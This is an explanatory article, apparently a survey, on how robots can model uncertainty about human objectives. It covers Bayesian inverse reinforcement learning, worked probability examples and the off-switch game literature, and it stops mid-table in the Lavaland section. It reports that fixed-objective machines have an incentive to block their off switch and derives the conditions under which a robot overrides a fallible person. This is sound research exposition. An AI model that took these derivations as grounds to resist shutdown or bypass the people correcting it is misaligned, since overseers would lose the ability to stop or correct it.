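# Modelling uncertainty about a human's objective as a safety requirement in robotics

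## What it means for a robot to be unsure what a person wants

Human–robot interaction is the branch of robotics that deals with machines working for people or close to them, such as arms that pass parts across a bench, devices that help someone dress, and cars that share a road with human drivers. These machines need some idea of what the people around them want, and because usually nobody has written that down in a form they can use, they have to infer it from what people do. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists handovers, shared workspaces, controls operated jointly by a user and a machine, and robots that move among pedestrians as settings where researchers have built this kind of inference.

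A robot can misjudge what a person wants and then do the wrong thing quickly and competently. One proposed safeguard is for a safety-critical robot, meaning one whose mistakes can hurt somebody or break something, to hold a probability distribution over the things the person might want instead of committing to a single best guess. The robot would use the width of that distribution to decide whether to act, act cautiously or ask. Researchers disagree about how much safer this makes the robot, but the method is fairly simple, and an example with two hypotheses and two routes shows most of it.

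### Wishes for the robot and aims of one's own

"The human's objective" can mean what a person wants the robot to do or what they are trying to do themselves. A driverless car has to deal with both. It shares its passenger's objective, while the drivers around it are trying to reach their own destinations and sometimes compete with it for the road (Dragan, 2017, *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*). The passenger's objective determines what the car should aim for, and knowing the other drivers' objectives helps it predict what they will do next.

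Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, study what a person wants a robot to do. In their running example, a robot arm carries a coffee mug from the top of a cabinet down to a table while someone sits nearby. If the arm tilts the mug or carries it higher than the person likes, the person may push the arm. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so they give way safely and return to the old path once the person lets go. Losey and colleagues treat it as evidence about an objective that only the person knows, and that may differ between users or from day to day.

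In the experiments in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), a small quadcopter has to cross a room in which a person is walking. The person wants the robot only to keep away. The quadcopter plans at speeds of up to 0.25 metres per second in each direction and the person walks at about 1 metre per second, so a late dodge may not be enough, and the robot has to predict where the person will go. It uses the person's apparent destination to estimate how likely they are to be in each part of the room at each coming moment, and it accepts only paths with a collision probability of at most 1%.

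Inferring what a person wants and predicting where they are going use the same mathematics, and Dragan writes both in one notation. The consequences of a wrong inference differ, however. A robot that misjudges what someone wants does the wrong job, while an error about where they are going leaves it in the wrong place when they arrive. The possibilities the robot has to consider also differ. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) contrasts the discrete set of places a pedestrian might be walking to with the more complex set of ways someone might want a robot arm to move.

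Inferring people's aims can be useful even when nobody is in danger. Dragan describes an online study in which 234 people solved route-planning puzzles with a simulated robot. The robot did better when it replanned after each of the person's moves than when it stuck to its original plan, and better still when it inferred the person's next target and replanned before they got there.

### Reward functions

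To reason about objectives a robot needs them as numbers. A reward function is a rule that scores behaviour by how well it serves an objective. Roboticists often build it as a weighted sum of features, a feature being some measurable aspect of the behaviour:

reward(path) = w₁ × feature₁(path) + w₂ × feature₂(path) + …

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee. Four features matter in the task: the distance to a laptop, the height above the table, the distance to the person, and how upright the cup stays. The robot can measure all four, but it does not know how much weight the user gives to each. These weights vary from person to person, since one user may worry a great deal about the laptop and another only about spills.

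The robot's uncertainty about what the person wants thus becomes uncertainty about a short list of numbers, the weights. This is a big simplification, and if the person cares about something the designers supplied no feature for, no setting of the weights can express it.

### People who usually pick the better option

A robot can use behaviour as evidence about the weights only if it has a model of how the weights lead to behaviour. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often. Assuming that they always choose what is best by their own standards would be a mistake, because one clumsy movement would then permanently rule out the true weights.

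P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

Here β is the rationality coefficient, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow their objective. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, their choices become perfect. The formula comes from physics, where it is named after Ludwig Boltzmann. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which is about training AI systems from people's choices between pairs of outputs, calls the formula the standard model of human decision-making and notes that the usual methods treat β as fixed.

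When there are two options, the formula makes the better one exp(β × the difference in reward) times as likely to be chosen as the worse. At β = 1, a difference of 1 gives odds of 2.7 to 1, and a difference of 4 gives odds of about 55 to 1, so the modelled person chooses the worse option less often when more is at stake.

It also follows that β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), which studies systems that a user and a machine steer together, reports a best-fitting coefficient of 10 from 1,968 cursor movements with known targets. Because that value depends on the particular cost formula used, it does not mean those users were ten times as reliable as people with a coefficient of 1 in another experiment.

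### From behaviour back to objectives

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. Early methods returned a single reward function, but *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) argues that behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify just one. In its example, an expert keeps choosing an action that leads to one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The expert may be trying to reach any of the three, and the behaviour would look the same.

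Their remedy was to keep all the candidates and attach a probability to each by Bayes' rule:

P(objective | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | objective) × P(objective)

P(objective) is the prior, the robot's belief before it has seen anything. P(behaviour | objective) comes from the noisy-choice formula. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The robot multiplies the two probabilities for every candidate objective, then divides each product by the total so that the results add up to 1. These results are the posterior, the robot's distribution over possible objectives given the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to collect reward rather than, for example, experimenting, and that the expert's way of choosing stays the same. Because it stays the same, the robot can treat each action as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities together.

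### A mug, a laptop and two routes

Suppose a robot arm has to carry a mug across a desk, and each route has a cost, which is the negative of its reward. The long route has a cost of 1 for the extra time. The short route passes over the person's laptop and has a cost of 5 if they mind that and 0 if they are indifferent. The robot initially considers these two possibilities equally likely and assumes a rationality coefficient of 1. The person then guides the arm once along a route of their choosing.

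For a person who minds, the long route has a cost of 1 and the other route a cost of 5. The formula gives the long route a probability of exp(−1) ÷ (exp(−1) + exp(−5)), which is 0.368 ÷ 0.375, or 0.982. For an indifferent person, the costs are 1 and 0, and the probability of taking the long route is 0.368 ÷ 1.368, or 0.269.

| | Cost of long route | Cost of short route | Chance of showing long | Chance of showing short |
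|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person minds | 1 | 5 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| Person is indifferent | 1 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.731 |

If the person shows the long route, Bayes' rule gives

P(minds | long) = (0.5 × 0.982) ÷ (0.5 × 0.982 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.785

and if they show the short one,

P(minds | short) = (0.5 × 0.018) ÷ (0.5 × 0.018 + 0.5 × 0.731) = 0.024

A short-route demonstration changes the robot's belief much more than a long-route one, because someone who minds would hardly ever take the short route, whereas an indifferent person takes the long route about one time in four for no particular reason. A second long-route demonstration would raise the probability that the person minds from 0.785 to 0.930, and a third would raise it to 0.980.

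How much the robot learns from the same demonstration depends heavily on the coefficient β. A single long-route demonstration raises the belief to 0.955 when β is 3, but only to 0.558 when β is 0.1, and leaves it unchanged when β is zero.

A single coefficient for all features may also be too crude. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, imagine a teacher who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, and passes a laptop at varying distances. The laptop may not matter to the teacher, or it may matter but the teacher had too much else to attend to. The robot cannot tell which from the demonstrations alone. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own coefficient, which represents how much care the teacher took over it.

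If the laptop's coefficient is zero in the mug example, a person who minds but is not attending shows the short route as often as an indifferent person does, with probability 0.731. A short-route demonstration then leaves the robot's probability that the person minds at 0.5, whereas it would have dropped to 0.024 if the robot had assumed the person was attending.

Real problems have many more than two candidates. Outside a few special cases, the posterior can't be calculated exactly, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, so researchers approximate it. Ramachandran and Amir drew random samples from it. In *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems*, Brown (2025) says that earlier methods would have taken days for robots that learn from camera images, while his own takes a few minutes and uses a small number of comparisons between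 pairs of behaviours.

### Measuring the spread

A robot could instead keep only a point estimate, a single best guess at the objective with no record of how unsure it is. After one long-route demonstration, the best guess is "minds", and it would be the same whether its probability were 0.51 or 0.999. Ramachandran and Amir add that the posterior in such problems typically has several peaks, so the most probable reward function can represent the others poorly.

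A point estimate leaves out how widely the posterior is spread. If the unknown is a number, variance can measure this spread. The laptop cost is either 0 or 5, so its variance is 25 × p × (1 − p), where p is the probability that the person minds. The variance is 6.25 at the start, 4.22 after a long-route demonstration and 0.59 after a short-route one. Entropy also works when the unknown is not a number. With two candidates, it ranges from zero bits when one is certain to one bit when both are equally likely. The same three beliefs have entropies of 1, 0.75 and 0.16 bits.

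Entropy also lets a robot estimate how informative evidence will be before it arrives. At 50/50, the robot assigns probability 0.625 to a long-route demonstration and 0.375 to a short-route one. If it weights the entropy remaining after each outcome by these probabilities, it can expect one demonstration to remove about 0.47 bits of its uncertainty. This expected drop is the mutual information between the evidence and the objective. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) describes picking the question with the largest expected drop as the state of the art, but argues that this drop can be the wrong quantity to maximize.

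Suppose the robot is certain that the person minds, but gives equal odds to a laptop penalty of 5 and one of 50. Its entropy is one bit, as high as at the start, yet the long route is right either way. For safety, it is often more useful to measure whether the candidates that remain plausible recommend different actions. In the original example they do, since "minds" favours the long route and "indifferent" the short one.

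A robot can know what a person wants and still be unable to predict which action the person will take. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that knows the exact value of every action, three of which tie for best. The expert might take any of the three, so the entropy over the expert's actions is high even though the learner has nothing left to learn about their values. A robot that asked a question whenever this entropy rose would keep asking pointless questions. Information gain avoids this problem because it is largest when each hypothesis makes a firm prediction and the predictions conflict, as *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) explains.

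A single measure of a belief's spread can hide what the robot is unsure about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues build a belief that is narrow for the laptop, completely flat for distance to the person, and close to zero for an apple that happens to be on the table. A robot with this belief knows quite well what to do about the laptop but has no idea how close it may come to the person.

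### Doubts of other kinds

The arm with the mug can be unsure about things other than what a person wants. Its camera may not show where the edge of the laptop is, and its grip may slip. Brown's *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust AI Systems* lists uncertainty over the objective alongside uncertainty about how the physical system behaves, what the sensors report, what can be done with an object, and how rational the human is. Li's *Personalizing Robot Assistance under Uncertainty about the Human* (2025) makes a similar distinction for robots that help people dress. Such a robot may not know what the person prefers, and it may also not know where their elbow is because it cannot see it. Li computes a box that should contain the hidden body position with high probability but gives no information about how the person would like to be dressed. In dressing experiments, the boxes contained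 the position 92% of the time.

These doubts call for different remedies. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, warns that a single confidence score can obscure the differences, and suggests that a robot may need to ask a clarifying question when an intention is unclear, look again when it doubts that an action worked, and use a different skill when a plan is infeasible. For example, asking the laptop's owner whether they mind does not help the robot grip a wet handle. The robot also cannot assume that its doubts are independent. If it has mistaken one object for another, Quartey notes, the same mistake can affect its reading of the instruction, its movement and its map of the room, and the agreement among them is then very weak evidence that they are right.

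Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, use a distinction from machine learning that cuts across these. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and information can reduce it, so a robot that cannot see the toy car it has to fetch should move and look. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world. Doubt about an objective is epistemic, but the noisy-choice model also treats the person's choices as partly random. Even a robot certain that the person minds would expect them to show the short route 1.8% of the time.

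### Where the positions part

Ramachandran and Amir also proved a theorem that poses a slight problem for the proposal. A robot designed only to do as well as possible on average, given its current beliefs, can compute the mean reward function and plan for that. It should therefore behave the same way under two posteriors with the same mean, even if one is narrow and the other wide. Some further reason is needed for the spread to govern what a safety-critical robot does, and supporters of the proposal offer three.

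A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let that person correct or stop it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) concludes from an argument of this type that nobody should build robots whose model of a person's utility gives only point predictions. The robot may also weigh bad outcomes and not just the average, and so prefer behaviour that turns out tolerably under every plausible objective. Finally, it can ask the person what they want when the answer is worth the trouble.

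Some critics argue that physical safety should not depend on reading intentions, and that a robot should be unable to injure a person whatever that person wants. Others accept that uncertainty makes a robot more willing to accept correction but argue that this protection doesn't last, because a robot becomes less unsure as it keeps learning. For example, three demonstrations of the long route raised the arm's confidence from 0.5 to 0.98.

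Which side is right depends largely on whether the robot's hypotheses include the true objective, whether its stated confidence can be trusted, and whether people can give the answers it needs. The mug example assumes all three, because the person in it either minds or does not, chooses exactly as the formula with β = 1 predicts, and is available to guide the arm.

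## The case that uncertainty makes a robot accept correction

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem lets a robot plan for its average reward function and ignore the spread. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says this is valid only when no further evidence about the objective might arrive. A person reaching for the off switch provides such evidence. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel use this point to argue that a robot has a reason to welcome correction by a fallible person if it is unsure of its objective, and a reason to resist if it is certain.

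### Russell's three principles

In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people specify an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. But people seldom specify objectives completely. Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig describes a vacuum robot that earns a reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot maximizes its reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

Anyone who notices this will want to switch the robot off. But a robot with a fixed objective can't achieve that objective while it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot therefore has an incentive to keep people away from the switch, even without any survival instinct.

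His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

A robot that follows these principles still has a fixed goal, to serve the person, but it doesn't know what that involves and has to find out from them. A correction therefore helps it towards its goal, whereas for the vacuum robot it is an obstacle.

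### A game in which only the person knows the reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already formalised these ideas as a game between a human and a robot. Before play begins, the parameters of a reward function, θ, are drawn at random from a distribution that both players know, but only the human sees the result. At each step both players act, each observes what the other did, and both receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, the two actions and θ. The robot can score well only by doing what the human's reward function favours, even though it does not know that function.

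Because the payoffs are identical, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, so nobody has to program either behaviour separately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can act optimally using only the current state and its posterior over θ, without the rest of the interaction history. This makes the game much easier to solve than most games with private information, although it is still hard. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) later reduced the computation by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational.

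Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person behaves as if the robot were absent, which rules out teaching. The quickest way to make a cup of coffee, for example, is a poor way to show someone how to make one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. The human can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

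Suppose that every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, and that the true value is 0.52. A human working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that sees this and assumes the human chose as if working alone infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. The human could instead make one of each, worth 1.00. If the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human's choice loses 0.04 at first but adds 3.2 to the value of what the robot makes.

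### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reduce this kind of cooperation to a single decision. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U is positive if the action helps and negative if it harms. A robot that is off is worth zero. The person knows U, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or defer by announcing the action and waiting for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

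| Robot's move | Payoff if the person would allow the action | Payoff if the person would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Defer | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action worth U. The expected value of deferring is E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. A robot that doesn't defer will act if E[U] is positive and switch itself off if it is negative, so it can expect max(E[U], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference between the two:

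Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

If Δ is positive, deferring is the robot's best move.

The robot has an incentive to defer only if the person's decision depends on U, the action's value to that person. If the off switch worked at random and let the action through with a fixed probability p, deferring would be worth p × E[U]. That can never exceed the larger of E[U], the expected value of acting immediately, and zero, the value of switching off. A robot arm is in a similar position when its controller treats a person's push as a mere disturbance.

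### Proof for a person who never errs

A rational person allows the action when U is at least zero and stops it otherwise. A robot that defers to this person therefore receives max(U, 0), which is U when U is positive and zero otherwise.

max(U, 0) is never less than U or zero, so its average is at least E[U] and at least zero. Deferring is therefore at least as good as either alternative, and Δ can't be negative. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, then max(U, 0) is larger than zero in the first case and larger than U in the second, so deferring is better than both alternatives and Δ is positive.

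The proof also shows why a robot that would otherwise have acted gains from deferring to the person, who can stop the action if it is harmful. The expected gain is the probability that the action is harmful times the average harm when it is. The reasoning holds even if the robot is 99% confident that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this reasoning to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off on average.

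The robot arm with the mug illustrates this if taking the long route stands in for switching off. Compared with the long route, the short one gains 1 if the person is indifferent about the laptop and loses 4 if they mind. After one short-route demonstration, the robot assigns a probability of 0.024 that the person minds. The short route is then worth 0.976 × 1 − 0.024 × 4, or 0.88, on average, so a robot acting alone would take it. Deferring to a rational person is worth 0.976, which is 0.096 more, because it avoids a 0.024 chance of losing 4.

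At even odds, the robot's incentive to defer is 0.5. It peaks at 0.8 when the probability that the person minds is 0.2, because the two routes are then equally good on average and the robot's own judgement doesn't favour either. Entropy is largest at a probability of 0.5, so it would be a misleading guide to when this robot should defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out the case in which the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Write φ for the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ for the area to the left of it. The average of max(U, 0) is then μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ), and subtracting the larger of μ and zero leaves

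Δ = σ × φ(μ/σ) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/σ)

For a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, the incentive is 2 × 0.352 − 0.309, or 0.396. If the standard deviation is 0.5, it is 0.5 × 0.054 − 0.023, or 0.004. Both robots expect the action to do the same amount of good, but the more uncertain robot puts the chance of harm at 31%, and the other puts it at about 2%. Some incentive remains as long as the robot has any doubt, but at 0.004 even a slight loss from waiting would outweigh it.

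### People who make mistakes

Real people sometimes stop a robot that is doing the right thing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the noisy-choice formula for two options, so the person allows the action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)). A higher β means a less rational person, the opposite of the rationality coefficient. The following examples use β = 1, where both conventions give the same result.

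A robot that is certain that U is 1 values acting at 1. The person allows the action with probability 0.731, so deferring is worth 0.731. The robot overrides the person because deferring would lose 0.269. The same happens for any certain robot and any person who might err, because the robot can't learn anything about U from the person's decision and loses value when the person makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal for a certain robot only if the person is perfectly rational, and even then the robot gains nothing by it.

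Uncertainty can reverse this result. The table gives the incentive to defer for robots that all expect U to be 1 but differ in how sure they are.

| Standard deviation of the robot's belief | Incentive with a rational person | Incentive with a noisy person (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.269 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.231 |
| 1 | 0.083 | −0.125 |
| 1.5 | 0.227 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.396 | 0.210 |

The person in the last column is equally fallible in every row. Robots whose estimate of U has a standard deviation of 1 or less override this person, and robots with a standard deviation of 1.5 or more defer. This is the argument at its strongest, because the robot's best estimate of U is the same in every row and only the standard deviation determines whether it accepts correction.

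For normally distributed beliefs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the person becomes more willing to allow the action as U rises, and a correction is any decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections tend to come when U is low, and it grows with the variance of the robot's belief. The second term is what the robot would lose if corrections came at random. If the person were no more likely to allow good actions than bad ones, the first term would be zero and no amount of uncertainty would make deferring worthwhile.

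### When overriding is reasonable

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a robot should always defer. They imagine an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool with no adult on board, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, which is to drive safely to the school, and the toddler probably wouldn't understand the problem if something went wrong. They add that the example is about limited reasoning and doesn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

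Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, generalise the calculation to any belief and any pattern of human error, arguing that bell-curve beliefs and the noisy-choice formula are often unnatural assumptions. They treat a fallible person as a rational one whose utility function is random. With some probability this person maximises their real utility, and otherwise they maximise its exact opposite. When there are only two options, maximising the opposite utility is the same as choosing wrongly, so game theory for rational players can handle human error.

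The robot then needs only five numbers. These are the probability that the action is beneficial, its average benefit if it is, its average harm if it isn't, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Rearranged, their result is that deferring is better than acting when

P(harmful) × P(person stops a harmful action) × average harm > P(beneficial) × P(person stops a beneficial action) × average benefit

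The robot should defer if the expected harm that the person would prevent is larger than the expected benefit that they would block by mistake. For the arm with the mug after one short-route demonstration, the expected harm prevented is 0.024 × 0.982 × 4, or 0.094, and the expected benefit blocked is 0.976 × 0.269 × 1, or 0.262, so the robot takes the short route without asking. A similar comparison between deferring and the long route gives the upper limit. The robot defers only when the probability that the person minds is between about 6% and 91%. Above that, it takes the long route without offering the short one.

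Outside these limits, the robot bypasses the person, even though the person knows whether they mind about the laptop and asking seems easy. It does so because the model assumes that an indifferent person would refuse the short route 27% of the time. The range would widen if the person were more reliable, and would include every probability except 0 and 1 if they were perfectly reliable. The robot's willingness to accept correction depends as much on its estimate of the person's reliability as on its uncertainty about the objective. If it wrongly judges a competent adult to be unreliable, it will override them as readily as it would a toddler.

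Some of this overriding is intentional. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows that a robot can improve on a person's own decisions only if it sometimes departs from their orders. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from work by Milli and colleagues, in which a robot that blindly obeys an imperfectly rational person provides less value than it could by acting on a good model of their preferences. The same paper notes that the argument for deference weakens if the robot is overconfident, or if it can get the same information without keeping the off switch working. Critics cite these weaknesses, among others, to argue that the protection doesn't last.

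Designers also can't rely on making a robot very unsure of what its human wants, because the robot becomes less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who sells robots to customers with varying tastes. Each robot receives a noisy signal of its customer's preference, and the designer can make it less certain by programming it to trust that signal less. In their calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched that of the correct Bayesian posterior. Uncertainty beyond that point strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. They conclude that a robot will be ineffective if it is underconfident and difficult to correct if it is overconfident.

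### Robots that learn preferences from choices

In the original game, the robot starts with a belief about U. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) add the step in which the robot learns this belief. They also criticise the 2017 reformulation, arguing that people who minimise their own utility are unrealistic and that its robot never learns anyone's preferences.

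In a signalling game, an informed player sends a message to an uninformed player, who then acts. Here the message is a set of choices. In one example, a person looking for the best risotto recipe compares versions with different amounts of butter, preferring 6.5 units to 3.5 and 7 to 5. The robot uses these choices to compute a posterior over the person's utility function. It then has a new option, such as a different recipe, and can implement it immediately, keep the existing one or defer. A boundedly rational person, one who is rational only within the limits of their abilities, compares the options with random noise added to each utility.

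| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational person | Deferring ties with the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Boundedly rational person | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is optimal if the doubt is large enough compared with the person's errors |

The proof for a rational person is essentially the one given above. If the person is boundedly rational and the robot is certain of each option's value, the person picks the new option with some probability strictly between 0 and 1. The value of deferring is then a weighted average of the two options' values. Because those values differ, the average is always less than the larger one, which the robot can get by deciding for itself.

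Benavoli and colleagues conclude that a robot working with a boundedly rational person will remain under supervision only if it is uncertain about that person's utility. The result applies to any robot that is certain, including one that has learned the wrong preferences, which is the case where correction matters most.

Two variations show how sensitive the result is to the model's details. If there is any penalty for communicating, the tie in the upper left of the table disappears, and a robot that is certain of the person's objective bypasses even a perfectly rational person. Benavoli and colleagues advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for messages. In the other variation, the person makes no random errors but can't distinguish between options with very close utilities. A robot that is certain then has a reason to bypass the person only when the options are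 close, and it loses nothing by deferring when the difference is clear.

They also ran 1,000 simulations to see how much the quality of the robot's posterior matters. In each simulation they drew a utility function at random, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and let the robot choose between acting, doing nothing and deferring. They compared four methods:

- a point estimate, such as an ordinary neural network would give;
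- Laplace's approximation, which fits a bell curve around the most probable utility function;
- expectation propagation, which chooses the bell curve by matching the posterior's mean and spread;
- sampling from the true posterior, which is lopsided and not a bell curve.

The robot with the point estimate never deferred. The other three made decisions similar to each other's. Sampling came closest to the optimal decisions but needed the most computation. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that it is better to be approximately Bayesian than to ignore uncertainty.

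Their proof already implies that the point-estimate robot would never defer, so the simulations are more informative about the other three methods. They suggest that even an approximation of the posterior that takes little compute preserves the incentive to defer. However, the simulated people had the kind of utility functions assumed in the robot's model, and the comparison counts how often the robot deferred, not how much harm this prevented. Benavoli and colleagues' model also requires the person and the robot to share the same prior, which they say is unlikely in real applications.

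### What "necessary" means

A robot of this kind gains by deferring to a fallible person only if it is uncertain, but uncertainty does not guarantee a gain. In the table for a mean of 1, the robots with standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 are uncertain, yet both override the noisy person. A manufacturer that replaced a point estimate with a narrow posterior would make its robot uncertain, but the robot might behave exactly as before.

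The robot can also be uncertain about U, the value of an action, because it lacks a fact about the situation, even if it knows what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's utility function could still choose an action that the person knows to be disastrous. If the arm knows that the person is indifferent about the laptop but can't see that the mug is cracked, it has the same reason to let them intervene. Strictly, the theorem requires uncertainty about whether an action is good, and uncertainty about the objective is one source of that.

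Finally, the condition applies only to robots that decide whether to accept correction by calculating expected utility, and designers can build robots that don't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a framework by Nayebi that provably meets criteria for accepting correction without uncertainty about preferences. The framework ranks some goals strictly above others, so that no amount of success on a lower goal can make up for failure on a higher one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon adopt the same kind of ranking for shutdown commands in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which extends their own proof. A car built this way would stop whenever anyone pressed the button, including the toddler.

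## The case for planning cautiously when the objective is unclear

An off switch is of little use when nobody is there to press it. Suppose the arm with the mug is working at night in an empty office. It has seen the laptop's owner take the short route once, so it estimates a 0.024 chance that the owner minds, and it can't learn more before choosing a route. Supporters of cautious planning argue that this uncertainty should still affect its choice.

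### Why a distribution is not enough

By Ramachandran and Amir's theorem, the doubt has no effect if the robot simply maximises expected reward. For a weighted sum of features, one line of algebra shows why:

E[w · φ(path)] = E[w] · φ(path)

Here w is the list of weights and φ(path) is the list of feature values for a path. In the mug example, the average cost of passing over the laptop is 5p, where p is the probability that the owner minds. The arm takes the short route whenever 5p is less than 1, the cost of the long route. An arm that assigns an 18% probability to a cost of 5 therefore takes the short route, as does one that is certain the cost is 0.9, although only the first might incur a cost of 5.

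A robot that holds a distribution over objectives will act differently from one that holds only the average if it can gather information, for instance by asking, or if it is averse to risk. It can't gather information in the empty office, so only risk aversion can change what it does. The simplest risk-averse planner compares the worst outcome of each route. It takes the long route, which has a worst-case penalty of 1, over the short route, which has a worst-case penalty of 5.

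### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) combined this kind of planning with a new source of doubt about the objective. Engineers often write a robot's reward function by hand, with particular situations in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer wants a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her reward function gives it no meaningful score, and a robot that takes the function literally may drive into it.

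Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The robot assumes that the engineer probably wrote something that works well in the environments she had in mind:

P(written | intended) ∝ exp(β × the average intended reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in those environments)

The coefficient β measures how good the engineer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

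P(intended | written) ∝ exp(β × w · φ̃) ÷ Z(w) × P(intended)

In this formula, w is the list of intended weights, and φ̃ lists the average feature values the robot would collect in the engineer's environments if it followed the written reward.

Suppose the engineer who programs the mug arm could penalise passing over laptops in its reward function, but writes one without the penalty. If she tested it only on bare desks, the penalty would have made no difference to the arm's movements, so her choice is no evidence of whether she minds the arm passing over laptops, and a robot that began at 50/50 stays there. If there was a laptop on her test desk, her function would have sent the arm over it. With β = 1, her choice is then as informative as a short-route demonstration, and the robot's belief that she minds drops to 0.024.

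The normalising constant Z(w) sums exp(β × intended reward) over all the reward functions the engineer could have written. Without it, an intended reward that scored every behaviour highly would seem to fit any evidence. Z(w) is the hard part to compute, because each term requires the robot to solve a planning problem to work out how it would behave under another written reward, and there may be infinitely many terms.

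Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of possible written rewards and solves the planning problem for each. The other replaces the sum over written rewards with a sum over paths, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out what the written reward would make it do in the engineer's environments, then treats that behaviour as if someone had demonstrated it β times, where β is larger the more the robot trusts the engineer.

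### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. They measured how often robots touched the lava, comparing a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case.

| Condition | What the robot could observe | What could go wrong |
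|---|---|---|
| Side effects | A separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | The written reward says nothing useful about lava |
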